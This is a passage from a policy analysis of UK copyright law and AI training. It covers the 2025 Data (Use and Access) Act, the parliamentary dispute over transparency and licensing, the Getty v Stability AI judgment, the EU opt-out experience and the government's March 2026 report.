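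Clement-Jones's better argument was that a duty of transparency did not settle the rest of the policy. The government had made transparency a condition of its preferred option, so it could have accepted the principle and still chosen between licensing and an opt-out. Ministers' objection was fair against the January package, which would have kept the existing licensing rules and extended them to models from abroad. It was much weaker against 49D, under which ministers would have written the rules themselves after the government's report. Kyle had also said he regretted that the government, by naming a preferred option, had seemed to take a side too early.

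By June the argument was largely about which House should prevail. Jones said MPs had voted the amendments down three times, and the delay was holding up new offences against intimate deepfakes and help for bereaved parents. Clement-Jones replied that the Bill was not a manifesto commitment, so peers were not bound by the Salisbury convention, under which the Lords does not block measures that the governing party promised at an election. He may well have been right, but the Lords is generally expected to give way to the Commons in the end whether or not a bill was in the manifesto, and Kidron accepted this when she stopped after 4 June.

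Some MPs were also more uneasy than the Commons votes showed. Lord Russell of Liverpool, who watched one of the Commons debates in May, counted thirteen interventions during Kyle's speech, all expressing concern and nine of them from Labour backbenchers.

### What the 2025 Act contains

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI. On 2 June, Jones announced three concessions, which the government then wrote into the Bill. Ministers would also have to cover AI models trained abroad in the report, and state who should enforce any new rules and how. They would have nine months instead of twelve, a change that appears in the final amendments of 11 June in Hansard. If they had not finished within six months, they would have to give Parliament a progress report. Jones later gave the deadline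 for the full report as 18 March 2026.

Kidron welcomed these changes but did not think they were substantial, and said she had first heard of them during the debate. Outside the Act, ministers also promised working groups of technology and creative businesses, and another of parliamentarians. Clement-Jones asked what was "so enticing about merely more talking".

All of these duties fall on the government. The Act does not require an AI developer to disclose anything, so if the novelist asked the company about her book, it would not have to reply.

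## The case for an exception, and the evidence on the disputed points

Technology companies would argue that training on a novelist's book takes nothing that belongs to her. They want Parliament to permit such training through an exception for commercial text and data mining (TDM), with or without an opt-out. According to *AI and copyright*, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry page, the trade bodies Startup Coalition, techUK and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) gave evidence on 9 December 2025. Google gave evidence the following January.

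### The case for an exception

Copyright protects expression, and the companies say that training doesn't use it. Meta described training as extracting "non-expressive data and grammatical patterns" from works, in evidence collected in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). Others compared training to human learning, arguing that a novelist can learn how thrillers work by reading them, so a developer shouldn't have to pay when a model does the same.

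The US Copyright Office has rejected this comparison because people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas developers make perfect digital copies, and the resulting models can produce competing works at enormous speed. This seems legally right, since a person who photocopied a library to study it would need permission too. But the companies are asking for a change in the law, and Parliament could reasonably permit copies that nobody reads and that harm nobody. The argument therefore depends on whether the finished model competes with authors, and the UK government accepts that it may.

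Google argued that its systems produce "wholly new content" and are not databases of old works. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee replied that Gemini and Google's AI search features retrieve and summarise particular web pages when they answer. An adviser to the EU's highest court has since suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That opinion concerns a model's output, so a developer could be held liable for infringing responses and still be free to train.

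Matthew Sinclair of the CCIA instead told peers that any single item contributes "in effect, zero" to a large training dataset, so developers should need licences only for distinctive datasets or for copyright material in a model's outputs. He is probably right about the single item. But a radio station could drop any one song without losing listeners, and stations still pay for music, usually through a blanket licence. If each work is worth very little, that is a reason for a low price and a collective licence. It is a reason for a price of zero only if collecting the payments would cost more than they are worth.

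The cost of collecting data is a problem for small firms because a start-up with ten staff cannot employ people to negotiate with publishers, as a company like Google can. Vinous Ali of Startup Coalition said public investment in AI would be wasted "if start-ups do not have access to the data they need to create". The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, thought that free access at the research stage would mainly benefit the large developers. Both can be right, because licence fees are a heavier burden on a start-up, but Google would save far more money from free access.

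CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, proposed a compromise that would help the start-up. Anyone could use works for research and development, and the duties to license and disclose would begin when a product reached the market. The News Media Association objected that publishers would lose their bargaining power just when it matters most, and that nobody had defined "market entry". The missing definition looks fixable, but the loss of bargaining power is harder to answer, because by the time a product launches the developer has already got what it needed from the works.

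Finally, the companies argued, as ministers had when opposing compulsory licensing, that developers would go elsewhere. Besides the EU and the United States, developers could choose Japan or Singapore, whose broad exceptions cover commercial mining. Google warned that Britain would struggle to attract AI investment without an exception of its own.

### Is UK law clear?

Clement-Jones and the creative industries say that the law already requires a licence. Two legal scholars who gave evidence to the Lords committee broadly agreed. Hayleigh Bosher of Brunel University said that the right to control copying covers temporary and partial copies, and that neither of the exceptions in sections 28A and 29A fits the training of commercial models. Andres Guadamuz concluded, a little more cautiously, that unauthorised copying for training is "capable of constituting infringement".

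The technology witnesses mostly argued that training was not the sort of copying the 1988 Act was meant to regulate, rather than that an existing exception covered them. Section 17 makes that argument harder because it expressly includes electronic storage. Google and Microsoft made a stronger argument that research partnerships between universities and companies are difficult to classify as commercial or non-commercial. So the law looks fairly clear for a company that copies novels onto a UK server to build a chatbot, but less clear for a joint research project that might lead to a product.

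No British court has confirmed this. The obvious opportunity came when Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, an English company. Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its pictures from the web to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith explained that Getty had abandoned this claim shortly before closing submissions because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty also dropped its complaint about infringing images the model had generated, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

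The judge therefore never decided whether training on copyright works without a licence is lawful in the UK. In a further High Court ruling that December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she dismissed the abandoned claims but had the order record how they had ended, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them.

Clement-Jones is probably right about commercial training in Britain. But the courts may not test his reading of the law for years, because an author can't sue over training until someone trains a model there.

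### Can UK law reach models trained abroad?

UK law gives copyright owners one way to act against things made abroad, a claim for secondary infringement. If a shop imports pirate DVDs pressed abroad, for example, the film company can sue the shop. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that secondary infringement covers people who import or deal in an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Under section 27(3) of the 1988 Act, an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

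Getty pursued this part of its claim to the end. It argued that Stable Diffusion's parameters were such an article because producing them in Britain would have meant copying its photographs. It did not claim that the parameters contained the photographs.

The judge accepted that an article need not be a physical object, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explained, so software could in principle count just as a DVD does. But she held that something that has never stored a copy of a work cannot be an infringing copy of it. She described the parameters as "purely the product of the patterns and features" that the model had learned in training, in a passage quoted by Latham & Watkins. On this reasoning, training a model could be unlawful without making the model itself an infringing copy.

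Getty won in part on trade marks, because some generated images carried versions of its watermark. That does little to help authors, whose books have no watermark for a model to imitate. Gringras and Righini (2025), in *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, concluded that companies training models outside the UK "face little legal threat inside it".

This may not last. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model was new to the courts and "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on it. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* discusses the appeal. If Getty wins, distributing some foreign-trained models in Britain could infringe copyright, and Clement-Jones would get much of the overseas reach he wanted without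 a new law. But Getty's argument fits models that people download better than a chatbot that runs on American servers and sends only its answers to Britain.

A defeat for Getty would not settle the question either. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted that models sometimes memorise passages or images and reproduce them later. Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures, so an author who could extract most of a novel from a language model would have a different case.

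Parliament could avoid the problem by regulating products when companies sell them in Britain, as Clement-Jones proposed for disclosure. The EU's AI Act already requires developers that put general-purpose models on the European market to publish summaries of their training data. A disclosure rule is easier to extend abroad than a licensing rule because it requires a company only to provide information about its product. Under a licensing rule, Britain would have to decide whether copying in California was lawful.

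Training abroad has also become legally riskier. On 29 September 2026 an American federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against Ross, a company whose AI tool answered lawyers' questions with relevant passages from court opinions. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported that training on another company's editorial work was not fair use. Mills (2026) writes in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court held that fair use fails where a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. If so, the licensing deals that Clement-Jones listed in January 2025 could matter in American courts too, because each deal is evidence of a market.

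The Ross ruling has limited significance. Ross's product found existing passages and did not write new ones, and the ruling does not bind courts in California, where many AI companies are based. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is also narrow, because it concerned books the company had taken from pirate libraries, a problem a developer can avoid by buying the books.

### How the opt-out has worked in the EU

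The opt-out that ministers preferred resembled Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Member states had to put the directive into national law by June 2021, so by autumn 2026 Europe had roughly five years' experience with this kind of opt-out.

The results are poor. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), written for a European Commission consultation in October, says that there is still no agreed standard for reserving rights and that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It adds that developers also struggle to work out who owns what and to comply with the various ways of reserving rights. Creative Commons has no obvious reason to exaggerate the failings of an exception, since it provides free licences for people who want to share their work and asks in the same document for broader research exceptions.

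Creative Commons wants to repair the system with a common standard and an EU register of opt-outs. A register would give developers one place to look, and it might help photographers whose pictures appear on other people's websites. But somebody would have to match every copy of a picture to its entry, and owners would have to know that the register existed. The European evidence shows that an opt-out works badly if it is introduced before the tools are ready, but it is weaker evidence that no opt-out could work.

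The British plan also had little support. Of the online respondents to the government's consultation, 88% wanted licensing in all cases and 3% chose the proposed exception with an opt-out, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported. Only 0.5% wanted a broad exception with no opt-out. These numbers are a bad guide to public opinion, because most responses came from the creative sector and many used template letters. The objections of some AI developers and researchers are more telling. They told the government that the opt-out would be stricter than the rules in other countries, and so would not attract developers to Britain.

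Other governments are still considering a copyright exception for AI. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* reported on a leaked Australian plan for an exemption with an opt-out.

### What would each option do to the economy?

The technology sector's main figures come from an analysis by the consultancy Europe Economics and the CCIA, which Meta cited to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The analysis estimated that the UK would secure $6.4 billion of AI investment in 2025 with a commercial exception, and between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion without one. The exception would therefore be worth $3.2 billion to $4.5 billion that year.

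The crucial assumption is that $4.3 billion of the larger total is "TDM-sensitive", meaning it depends on the rules for data mining. If companies choose where to invest mainly based on electricity, staff or customers, the benefit shrinks quickly. The upper estimate of the loss is slightly larger than all the investment classed as sensitive. The CCIA also represents companies that would gain from the exception. Since 2025 has passed without an exception, somebody could compare the forecast with actual investment, though the result would depend heavily on what they counted as AI investment.

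The committee compared the sizes of the two sectors and called an exception "a poor bet". The creative industries contributed £124 billion to the economy in 2023 and employed 2.4 million people, against £11.8 billion and about 86,000 people for the AI sector in 2024. But no option would abolish either sector, so what matters is how much each would grow or shrink under a given rule, and these totals don't show that. The government also expects most of the gains from AI to come from its use by businesses throughout the economy, and those businesses can use models trained in other countries.

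The 2025 Act required ministers to assess the economic impact of all four options, and they published the assessment on 18 March 2026 alongside their report on copyright and AI. In the report, the UK government called the evidence on how copyright affects AI in Britain "limited and uncertain". It did not know whether changing the law would attract significant investment, or how much the country would benefit if it did. It also could not say how copyright affects businesses that use AI, especially as autonomous agents spread. The effect on licensing was unclear too, partly because companies disclose little about their deals. In addition, most training will probably happen in the most permissive countries, whose rules are before the courts.

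If developers will train in America whatever Britain does, a strict licensing law will not earn authors much from training, and an exception will not attract much investment, because a developer that can already train in America has little reason to move. The economic case for an exception depends on there being a fair number of companies that would train in Britain with an exception but go elsewhere without one, and nobody has shown that there are many.

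### The two reports of March 2026

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its findings on 6 March, after hearing from 21 witnesses. It asked the government to rule out an exception with an opt-out, to make transparency about training data a legal duty and to support a market in licences. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) describes this as a "licensing-first" approach, with disclosure more detailed than the summaries required in the EU. Clement-Jones was not on the committee, but most of its recommendations match his position.

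The committee differed from Lord Clement-Jones in a few ways. It left whether unlicensed training infringes copyright to the courts, although it saw no need to reform the law. It gave more attention to the cost of disclosure for small British AI firms. One member, Lord Tarassenko, had warned peers about start-ups in May 2025. The committee also wanted the government to support British AI models with open training records, and to protect performers and artists from digital replicas and imitations of their style.

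Twelve days later the government met Clement-Jones's most direct request, saying that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". This fell short of what the committee wanted, because the government could still return to that option. Ministers said they would gather more evidence, consider other approaches, and not change copyright law until they were confident that the change would work.

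Clement-Jones got much less on disclosure. The UK government agreed that transparency helps copyright owners assert their rights, but proposed only to develop "best practice" with industry and experts, which might inform later legislation. He had already said voluntary measures would not be enough. For models developed abroad, ministers proposed to keep monitoring other countries and the courts.

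Ministers also decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now, which is closer to Lord Clement-Jones's position than it sounds. Many creative organisations had told them to leave the market alone and make developers disclose what they use, expecting that licences would follow. Ministers accepted the advice on the market but not the advice on disclosure.

In May, the Communications and Digital Committee published the government's formal reply, which left this policy in place. The committee had asked for a final decision within a year.

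### Progress since March

Ministers have mostly promised further work. Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the works they use, and had more than 10,000 signatures. The government answered on 27 August without offering such a duty. It said it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a review, announced in March, of how creators can control their work.

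In January the secretaries of state for technology and for culture gave evidence to the Lords committee together. The government then reorganised its departments, and by October it was unclear which minister and department were responsible for AI and copyright. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, began her letter of 13 October to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, media and online safety, with that question (House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

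She also asked when ministers now expected to open a consultation on digital replicas, which they had planned to start in the summer. She asked what progress they had made in setting up a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, which was due to publish an interim report that autumn. The review of creators' control, which was supposed to deal with transparency, had not appeared either. She asked Murray to reply by 30 October.
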